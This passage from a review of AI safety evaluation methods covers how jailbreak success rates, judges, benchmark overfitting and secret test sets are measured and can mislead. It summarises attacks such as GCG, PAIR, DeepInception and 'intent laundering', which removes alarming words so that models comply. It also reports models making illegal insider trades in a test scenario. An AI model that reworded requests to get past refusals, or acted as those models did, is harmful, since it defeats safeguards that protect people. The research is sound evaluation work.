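The formula applies to one request at a time, so applying it to the average rate across many requests can give the wrong result. For example, two models could each comply with 20% of requests on a single attempt but have very different rates after 49 attempts. If the first always complies with the same 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80, its rate is still 20%. If the second has a 20% chance of complying with every request on each attempt, its rate is above 99.9%. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 partly from the first pattern towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but fewer had practically no chance of succeeding. Most of the increase in scores came from allowing many attempts, although Huang and colleagues had taken it as a sign that certain settings make models more vulnerable.

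If repeating a request can succeed this often, a new jailbreak should have to do better than repetition. Chu and colleagues allowed each of their 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but sent the undisguised requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the undisguised requests 50 attempts as well, on Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, and the success rate reached 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The 0.83 is also weak evidence of danger, since many of these 160 requests were innocuous and models often produce gibberish at high temperatures, which a judge may score incorrectly.

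Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, removed some of these doubts by using 50 plainly harmful requests and an ordinary temperature. With one attempt per request, none succeeded on Llama 2 7B according to any of the three judges. With 100 attempts per request, the success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. One of the researchers read the answers and, using informal criteria, put the rate at about 42%. Even that is far above the single-attempt rate of zero, though the model is old and small, and the sample of requests is also small.

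The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, DeepInception and a rewriting attack. When DeepInception got one attempt per request and the rewriting attack got up to 25, their success rates were 32% and 64%. When each got at most five, the rates were 66% and 16%. The second test also let the rewriting attack run fewer separate searches, so the number of attempts does not explain the whole reversal.

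A prompt injection attack hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that the most robust model they tested resisted 87% of these attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget of up to 320.

The right number of attempts to allow depends on the situation being tested. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may need the success rate within three tries, but anyone who has downloaded a model can try thousands of times. If one attack gets more attempts than another, the difference in their success rates can't be credited to the attack itself.

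### The judge

The discussion so far assumes that the judge labels answers correctly. Nguyen and colleagues compared a keyword rule, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, with a language model that also scores how specific and convincing the answer is. A family of attacks that uses little-spoken languages had a 96.0% success rate under the keyword rule, the highest of eight attacks, and a 2.7% success rate under the language model, the lowest. The researchers examined 50 of the answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so the keyword rule was wrong to count those as successes. Neither the language model nor a trained classifier was consistently stricter than the other. For the DeepInception attack, the classifier found no successes among 150 answers, while the language model found 56.

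Those scores include differences in how each procedure picked an answer to judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, avoided this problem by giving eight judges identical answers, 520 from each of two Llama models attacked with GCG. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The lead researcher's own labels put the true rates at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is no real difference. Yet the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the moderation tool's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The HarmBench classifier had missed most of Llama 3's fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool receives only the answer, not the request, and had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

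The cutoff for counting an attack as successful can matter as much as the choice of judge. One of the eight judges scored answers from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted. Both cutoffs appear in published work. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

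Wan and colleagues also tested a much stronger attack, and its measured success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG's with all eight judges. The choice of judge is therefore most likely to mislead when the claimed improvement is small, although its effect can be larger when the judge also guides the attack. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the measured success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge, but each judge had both guided and scored its own run of the attack.

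Chouldechova and colleagues show how judge error enters the reported rate. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge correctly flags some share of the real successes, the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the failures, the false positive rate (FPR). The expected result is then

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

In their example, two models are equally safe, with *a* = 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different mistakes on each. Their figures imply that on the first model's answers the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives a reported success rate of 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. On the second model's answers it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The second model therefore looks much less safe, and a larger sample would make this false difference more statistically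 significant. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy, as papers often do, would not reveal the problem.

If the researchers knew both error rates for each model, they could rearrange the formula and recover the true rate as (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For the first model that is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.5. Few jailbreak studies report error rates separately for each model, although there is evidence that they differ between models. The developers of one jailbreak noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's refusals for compliance, but rarely did so with other models. Error rates also vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its judging system agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 examples but missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. If the true rate were 30% in both subjects and there were no false positives, the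 system would report about 20% for biology and 27% for cybersecurity.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless answers to the same request. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then appear to fail on almost every request.

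How often judges err is disputed, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic answer. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The answers came from five attacks on four open models, and the labellers rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. Four other judges, tested on a subset of 2,746 answers that was half harmful and half harmless, did only slightly better than chance on average. Combining judges did not help much, because they often made the same mistakes.

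The auditors labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, because most of the rest were obvious refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. The sample therefore excludes the easy cases, and "coin flip" describes how the other judges performed on flagged answers, not on everything a model writes. The sample also provides no information about the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed.

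Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reached a much more favourable result with 400 human-labelled answers that included refusals. The three best of six judges agreed with the labels 88% to 92% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was one of the three, at 88%, but the audit put its accuracy as low as 45% for one pairing of attack and model. Mu also tested the judges on 330 answers with no refusals. The best two scored 93% and 95%, while a judge that called every answer a failure would have scored 78%. The team behind the top-ranked judge also built the larger of the two datasets, though that judge came first on both.

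The two results are compatible if judges recognise refusals well and often misjudge answers that look compliant but contain little of use. An attack that makes thousands of attempts and stops at the first flagged answer selects for those answers. In one comparison in the audit, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before the auditors corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Their correction multiplies the rate by the share of flagged answers that were harmful. It can't add back the successes that the judge missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

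### Turning the results into one rate

A researcher who has tried several versions of an attack on a set of requests has to reduce the results to a single number. Maple and colleagues tried the bijection learning attack at 36 settings and the PAIR attack at nine, with 100 requests at each setting. The table gives three summaries of the same results: the average over all settings, the rate for the best setting, and the share of requests that succeeded under at least one setting.

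| Attack and target model | Average setting | Best setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |

A researcher could honestly report any of the three columns, but papers usually headline the middle one. Maple and colleagues say that figure exaggerates how well the attack typically works and understates how many requests a determined attacker could get through. The average is also flawed because it depends on which settings the researchers included. For Mistral-7B, 20 of the 36 settings had a success rate of 2% or less, and no competent attacker would keep using them.

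Papers also use the same name for different calculations. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one version of an attack succeeds, while others use it for the success rate of the single best version. In many papers they could not tell how the reported rate was calculated, and the published code often omitted the calculation.

Choosing the version with the highest measured success rate also biases the reported rate upward, even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose the researcher writes 20 versions of her stage-play disguise, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tests each on 100 requests. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, so she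 can expect her best version to score about 39%. That is about the same as the 38% the older trick scored in her first study, even though the true rate of every version is 30%.

If she runs the winner on 100 new requests, its expected score falls back to 30%. With 1,000 requests per version, the best of the 20 would score about 33%, so a larger sample reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The bias is also smaller if the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same requests. Chouldechova and colleagues list the best version's score on the requests used to choose it and its score on new requests as separate estimands, and note that the first generally rises with the number of versions tried.

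This kind of luck explains only a small part of the gaps in the table. If all 36 settings of bijection learning had been equally good against Mistral-7B, with a true rate of 15.9%, the best would have scored around 24%. It scored 81%, so some settings really were far better than others. A defender should want to know about those settings, and a reader comparing two attacks should want to know how many settings the researchers tried for each.

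### When no rate is needed

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to success rates that someone might compare. A red team that is only looking for an example of failure does not need a comparable rate, because one confirmed harmful answer is enough.

A search that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds some. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions never told anyone to look for. A report of no failures therefore means little unless the company discloses the instructions and the number of attempts.

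## Have models and safeguards been overfitted to public safety benchmarks?

Developers can download the same collections of harmful requests that outsiders use to test their models. A model that refuses nearly all of those requests may be hard to misuse, or it may only be good at refusing those particular ones. Several teams have checked this by writing new requests, and scores usually fall, sometimes by a lot. The cause is harder to identify, because at least four things can lower a score on new requests.

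### Four explanations for a falling score

Two of the explanations are contamination, when test items leak into the training data, and adaptive overfitting, when developers choose between versions by their public scores. Locked test sets guard against both. A model may also rely on surface wording. It might refuse requests that contain "bomb" or "without getting caught" and comply with equally harmful requests that don't. Finally, there may be a distribution shift, meaning that the new items differ in kind from the old ones, for example by being harder or covering other topics.

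Strictly speaking, only contamination and adaptive overfitting are overfitting to the test. When the problem is surface wording, the public score is accurate for requests worded like those in the test but is weak evidence of how the model handles others. Under distribution shift, the old score may be entirely correct.

Some notation makes the difference clearer. Let *S* be a model's score on the old items and *S*′ its score on the new ones. Let *P* and *P*′ be the scores it would get on an endless supply of unseen items of each kind. Then

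*S* − *S*′ = (*S* − *P*) + (*P* − *P*′) + (*P*′ − *S*′).

The first bracket contains contamination, adaptive overfitting, and some luck in which items the old test included. The second contains distribution shift, and surface wording if the new items are worded differently. The third is luck in the new sample. If researchers successfully reproduce the original procedure when making the new items, the second bracket is close to zero and any large fall must come from the first. Matched new items are therefore the most useful evidence, but other evidence is needed to tell all four explanations apart.

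| Explanation | Score on matched new items | What else would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Falls | Models can recite test items, and models trained before the test came out show no fall |
| Adaptive overfitting | Falls | The fall is largest for methods that developers tuned longest on the test |
| Surface wording | Holds | The score falls when someone rewords the same requests |
| Distribution shift | Holds, if the match is good | Models trained before the test came out also do worse on the new items |

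The explanations can also combine. A safeguard trained on public jailbreaks may learn the style of those jailbreaks more than their exact text, and the result would look like both contamination and reliance on surface wording.

### A guardrail that fell from 91% to 34%

The largest reported drop in accuracy between public and new prompts is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young tested ten guardrail models, which are separate classifiers that decide whether to block a request before it reaches the main model. Each classified 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B got 91.0% of the public prompts right, the best of the ten, but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 57-point gap.

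However, many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while Young framed most of the new ones as ordinary professional enquiries from researchers or business contacts. He acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to work. Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One of his examples is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a guardrail arguably should let through. His annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they may all have applied a questionable standard.

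Error rates also varied widely among the public prompts. Averaged over all the guardrails, the error rate was 57% on jailbreaks people used in 2022 and 2023, but between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark. If exposure alone explained the difference, the error rate would be lower on the older jailbreaks, because they had been available to developers for longer.

The two sets also had different proportions of harmless prompts, with about 500 among the 1,300 public prompts and 10 among the 145 new ones. A guardrail that blocks almost nothing gets the harmless prompts right and so gets a respectable public score. Young does not report accuracy on harmful prompts for each set, but his totals allow an estimate. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. His counts for the individual sources don't quite add up, so the estimates use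 the totals that reproduce his accuracy figures.

| Guardrail | All prompts: public | All prompts: new | Harmful only: public | Harmful only: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
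| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported gap of 26 points nearly disappears when only harmful prompts are counted. It missed most of those in both the public and new sets, and its public score was higher only because of the harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, and Young suggests that it may suit organisations that expect new attacks. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. The fall was real for the three guardrails with the best public scores, which caught more than 80% of the public harmful prompts but no more than half of the new ones.

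The cause of that fall is unclear. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, it may have learned to recognise open hostility, or a polite question about a vendor database may be harder to classify. Young suggests in his abstract that contamination may be responsible, but concedes in his limitations section that distribution shift or overfitting to a style of prompt could have produced the same gap. He could have separated these explanations by also testing new prompts in the blunt style of the public ones, to show the effect of exposure, and professional-sounding versions of the public prompts, to show the effect of wording.

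### Alarming words

Golchin and Wetter (2026) did test the wording, in *Intent Laundering*. They examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that many red-teaming papers use, and found them full of phrases that make bad intent obvious, such as "steal confidential information", which a real attacker would have good reason to avoid. They then removed this language from the requests while keeping the harmful aim, and sent both versions to ten models. The average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench, from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench, and from 3.5% to 88.1% on StrongREJECT, a collection they had not used when developing their procedure.

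This is much better evidence about wording than the guardrail study, because each new request is paired with an original meant to have the same aim. It still depends on whether the rewording preserved that aim, and on a language model's verdicts about the answers. Errors in those verdicts could make the effect much smaller, but probably could not remove it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people agreed with only 22% of an automated judge's harmful verdicts. If only 22% of the flagged answers to the reworded AdvBench requests were truly harmful, the success rate would still be 19%, about five times the uncorrected rate for the originals.

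The experiment does not show where the reliance on alarming words came from. Developers may have trained their models on requests in the AdvBench style, or the models may have picked up the association from ordinary text, where such words often accompany bad intentions. In either case, carefully writing another 520 requests to match AdvBench would not expose the weakness. The new requests would include the same alarming words, the models would refuse them, and the public score would appear sound.

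Golchin and Wetter also found that many of the requests are nearly the same. They measured the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 means identical. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at the same threshold. A model that refuses one of several near-identical requests will probably refuse the others, so 520 refusals on AdvBench are much weaker evidence than 520 refusals of unrelated requests.

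### When the published wording brings out worse behaviour

Aithos' blog post *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* describes an experiment in which some models did worst on the oldest public wording of a test scenario. People usually worry about the opposite, that exposure to a test will make a model look safer than it is. Scheurer and colleagues released the scenario in November 2023. It gives a model the opportunity to trade illegally on inside information, and GPT-4 often did so. Aithos wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, some close to the original in length and others much shorter or longer, and ran each variant 100 times on every model.

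Qwen 3 made the illegal trade in about 31% of runs with the published prompt, but almost never when the prompt was much shorter and rarely when it was much longer. LLaMA 3.3 made the trade in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt. Like Qwen 3, it behaved well on the much shorter variants, but its rates on the others were high and erratic. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade under any wording. A tester who used only the published prompt would have judged Qwen 3 considerably less safe than it was on many other versions of the same request.

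Aithos conjectures that the scenario may have been in the training data of Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 and given them a blind spot around it, but some of the results count against this. Several older models also did worst near the published wording, including Claude Haiku 3, whose training data should not have included the scenario. Aithos explains the older models' results by proposing that the wording happens to be good at bringing out the behaviour, but that would explain the newer models' results equally well. Qwen 3 also misbehaved about as often on new variants of similar length, which cannot have been in its training data.

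Selection could produce the same pattern. If Scheurer and colleagues adjusted their scenario until GPT-4 misbehaved often, their final wording would be unusually effective, and most paraphrases would be less effective on any similar model. Likewise, the best of twenty jailbreaks becomes less effective when the researcher tries it on new requests. Running each variant 100 times gives precise rates, but only for one scenario. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, only one of them on text containing the scenario, and compare their behaviour.

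### Scores that no longer separate models

High scores can also be a sign of trouble, because a test that nearly every model passes can't show which models are safer. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by researchers at Stanford, averages five datasets into one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the four that test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, and almost every model passed almost every item. Stewart and colleagues tried no new items, so their audit can't show whether the models have become safer or have learned the tests.

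The models passed only 67% of HarmBench, the fourth dataset, which left enough variation to study. Stewart and colleagues asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which of 81 models passed which of 398 items. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. They fitted several statistical models to 80% of the results and predicted the remaining 20%. The best statistical model with one ability had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

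The copyright items stood apart most clearly. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with recognising danger. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted the results better than one, but by a much smaller margin (0.278 against 0.293). Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) also needed more than one ability in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a larger analysis of eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Their three were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context.

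A change in score is harder to interpret when a test mixes different kinds of items. Suppose a model passes 40% of HarmBench's copyright items, which make up a quarter of the test, and 90% of the rest. Its overall score is 77.5%. On a new set with no copyright items it would score 90%, and on a set with a larger share of them it would score below 77.5%, although the model had not changed. The audit's results also depend on how items were scored. HELM uses two language models as judges instead of HarmBench's original classifier, and Stewart and colleagues counted an item as passed only if both judges gave it a perfect score.

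### Decades of reuse in other benchmarks

Researchers in image recognition have reused the same test sets for years, which in theory should cause serious adaptive overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of labelled images, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet.

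Despite this, Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely cause of the fall in scores. The order of the models stayed almost exactly the same, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the newer models had more time to adapt to the old test, so if their gains had been partly luck with particular images, those gains should have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. Distribution shift can therefore produce a fall of more than ten points even in a careful replication, so a similar fall on a safety test does not prove cheating.

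*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) also found little evidence of substantial overfitting in 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit models for prizes. It compared contestants' scores on a test set they could check throughout the competition with their scores on a separate set, used only once, that decided the final ranking. A more recent review of the site, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), reports that the two scores generally moved in parallel but differed widely in some competitions.

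Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) overfitted on purpose in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, whereas the studies above observed what researchers had already done. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and, against textbook rules, used the test scores to choose settings such as the learning rate. The scores rose by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 cases, the rise was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Tuning every model this way changed a model's rank in only 2 of the 40 cases, but tuning one model and not its rivals let it overtake a competitor in 18. An attack paper resembles this last situation if its authors refine their own attack on the test requests but run the older attacks with default settings.

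*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation for why reusing a benchmark does so little damage. Bertran, Roth and Wu had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, then gave fresh agents a summary of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. The fresh agents largely matched the original performance without seeing the validation set. A successful strategy is mostly a short list of familiar choices, which can't contain much information about the quirks of a particular test.

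The mathematics behind this also shows when the reassurance runs out. Let *M* be the number of different models that a process of development could have ended with, and *n* the number of independent test items. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of those models has a test score further from its true score than

√( ln(2*M*/δ) / 2*n* ).

*M* includes models that developers would have built if the scores had come out differently. Gelman and Loken make the same point about p-values. If developers made 20 yes-or-no decisions based on the test score, *M* is 2²⁰, or about a million. With δ at 0.05, the limit is then 1.3 points for a test of 50,000 items but 21 points for a test of 200. Actual overfitting is usually far below these limits. But public safety tests often contain only a few hundred requests, some of them near-duplicates, so the good record of large image benchmarks doesn't automatically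 carry over to them.

Applying the same formula to the guardrail study, with 1,300 independent prompts, 20 decisions could inflate the score by at most 8 points and 100 decisions by at most 17. Inflating it by 57 points would take more than a thousand decisions, so choosing between versions of Qwen3Guard is very unlikely to explain its fall. Training directly on the prompts could explain it, because training can give a model far more information about them than a series of decisions can.

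The formula also assumes that developers see only scores. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, the agents did overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. An automated attack that searches for whatever text satisfies a judge resembles these agents more than an ordinary research group.

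### Contamination in coding tests

The image studies provide little evidence about contamination, because the classifiers learned from fixed collections of training images. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which can include the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives direct evidence that this has happened. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects, in 2024 as a cleaner version of an earlier test. The company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

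Researchers at OpenAI used one model to question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the researchers considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

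The test also had faults unrelated to overfitting. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Scores on two tests can therefore also differ because one test has more faulty items. Safety tests have faulty items too, such as the request for dating-app tips that one study counted as harmful.

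Contamination probably works differently in refusal tests than in coding tests. To pass a coding problem from memory, a model has to recall a specific fix, and a researcher can catch it reciting one. In a refusal test, the right response is nearly always to refuse, so a model only has to recognise that a request looks like a test item, even if it can't recite any. This makes contamination harder to detect and harder to distinguish from a reliance on surface wording.

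### How close anyone has come to a matched safety test

No one appears to have rebuilt a refusal benchmark such as HarmBench by its original procedure and tested models on both versions. The closest attempt used TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark whose questions are designed to elicit common falsehoods. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions, without using language models, to match part of its "misconceptions" category. They then checked whether the two sets were interchangeable. People asked to pick the new question out of three succeeded 31% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A trained classifier could not reliably tell the sets apart, and three models that predated TruthfulQA did about equally well on both.

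Newer models often did worse on the new questions. Of the 20 models that Haimes and colleagues tested, the worst affected lost 16 points, GPT-3.5 lost 13, GPT-4 11 and Mistral 7B 8.5. They conclude that developers are gaming the benchmark, but they use "gaming" for any influence of the public questions on a model's development, including both contamination and adaptive overfitting. An earlier study measured how often three of these models could fill in a missing TruthfulQA answer word for word. Mistral 7B did so most often and lost the fewest points of the three, but three models are too few to show a relationship.

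The match in difficulty was also uncertain. For two of the three older models, the measured difference had an uncertainty of 7 or 8 points, so the new questions could have been somewhat harder without the comparison showing it. The older models were also weak, and new questions that are as hard as the old ones for weak models may be harder for strong ones. That could explain a fall of a few points, but less easily one of 16. The study is therefore reasonable evidence of overfitting to one part of one safety-related test, in models trained before 2024. GSM1k, a well-known set of new mathematics problems written to match an older test, failed the same checks when Haimes and colleagues applied them, so good matches are evidently hard to make.

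For refusals, the best available comparison is Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which replaced every prompt in a 2024 benchmark of requests that laws or company policies prohibit. The same judge scored 14 models on both sets, from 0 (complied with every request) to 1 (refused every request). The average score fell by only 0.06 on the new prompts. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets because their companies' filters blocked every request before it reached the model.

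These prompts came from a new procedure meant to make them more realistic, and half included a simple jailbreak, so they were not matched to the old ones. Scores fell by an average of 0.06 on prompts meant to be harder, which suggests that exposure to the old ones had not inflated most scores by much. But the ranking was less stable than with the image classifiers. Among the 12 models that the filters did not protect completely, Kimi K2 dropped from second place to seventh, and the rank correlation between the two sets was about 0.69. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 may have overfitted to the old prompts, or they may be especially weak against the new style.

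Of the four explanations, the safety evidence best supports reliance on surface wording. Golchin and Wetter reworded requests from three collections while keeping their aims the same, and found a very large effect. Aithos's variants also changed how often some models misbehaved, though in only one scenario. Distribution shift certainly contributed to the guardrail result, but nobody can say how much. Some contamination is likely, given the results of the coding and truthfulness tests, but no one has measured its effect on refusals. There is hardly any direct evidence of adaptive overfitting in safety tests. This is more a gap in the research than a reason for confidence, because the tests are so small that such overfitting could easily occur.

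A proper replication would need many requests. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 10% on requests like HarmBench's and higher on matched new requests that the developers have not seen. With 400 requests of each kind, an ordinary significance test on one model would detect the difference about four times in five if the rate on new requests were 17%, but only about one time in four if it were 13%. Researchers would have to keep the new requests secret to reuse them on later models. They would also need a reworded copy of each set, because a model that refuses blunt requests equally often in both sets could still comply when the same requests are phrased more politely.

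## Does keeping the test questions secret solve the problem?

A developer who never sees the test prompts can't train on them. But each score she gets back reveals a little about them, and she can use that to decide what to submit next. Secrecy therefore protects better against contamination than against adaptive overfitting.

### How scores give a hidden test away

Suppose an evaluator tests safety filters on 400 secret prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. A developer submits 400 filters, each of which blocks or passes a prompt based on an arbitrary calculation on the prompt's letters. Every filter has a true accuracy of 50%. On the secret prompts, some will score 53% and others 47% by chance, and the best of the 400 will score about 57%.

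She then builds one more filter, which takes a vote among the first 400 but reverses the verdicts of those that scored below 50%. Each voter is now right slightly more often than wrong on the test prompts, and combining their votes gives the new filter a score of about 79%. She gets this score without seeing a single test prompt, and the filter is still no better than chance on any other prompts. This is a version of the boosting attack that Blum and Hardt described in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions.

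Let *k* be the number of submissions and *n* the number of prompts. If the developer fixes all her submissions in advance, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as

√( log *k* / *n* ).

If a submission can depend on earlier scores, and the evaluator reports those scores exactly, the error can grow as

√( *k* / *n* ).

With 1,600 random filters instead of 400, the best single filter would score about 58%, but the vote would score about 94%. If an evaluator adds carefully chosen noise to the scores, the number of prompts she needs to hold the error at a fixed size grows only with √*k*. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a proof that no method can improve on this for adaptive questions in general.

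### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout. The developer gets a practice set, which she can use as she likes. The evaluator keeps a second set from the same source, and an algorithm called Thresholdout controls access to it:

1. The developer submits a method, and the algorithm scores it on both sets.
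2. The algorithm checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison.
3. If they don't, it returns the practice score, which she could have calculated herself.
4. If they do, it returns the secret score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering and the evaluator needs a new secret set.

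Suppose the developer of the random filters also had 400 practice prompts, and the threshold were ten points. Nearly all her filters would have scores on the two sets within ten points of each other, so the algorithm would return their practice scores, and she would have to build her vote from those. The vote would score about 79% on the practice prompts and about 50% on the secret ones, and the algorithm would then reveal the gap.

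The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that replacing any one prompt would barely change the answers. A developer who can't detect the effect of a single prompt can't tailor her method to it. The number of bad hypotheses this approach can handle is still limited, and according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), it grows only with the square of the size of the secret set.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder works without a practice set. The leaderboard shows only the best score so far, and the organiser sets a minimum step, say five points. If a new submission beats the record by more than that, the leaderboard shows its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the old record stays, and the developer learns only that her submission was not a clear improvement. Only one or two of the 400 random filters would change the record, so she would have almost nothing to vote with.

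A record can rise by five points at most 20 times, so there are few possible histories for her later choices to depend on. For a given accuracy, the Ladder therefore needs a test set of about the same order of magnitude as if she had chosen every submission in advance. Blum and Hardt also suggested that researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements behave as if a Ladder were in place. That could explain why image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions have survived so much reuse.

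The Ladder suits a contest better than a safety assessment because it reports a model's score only if that score beats the previous best. A regulator deciding whether to allow a mediocre model needs that model's score even if it doesn't.

### Several ways to be the best

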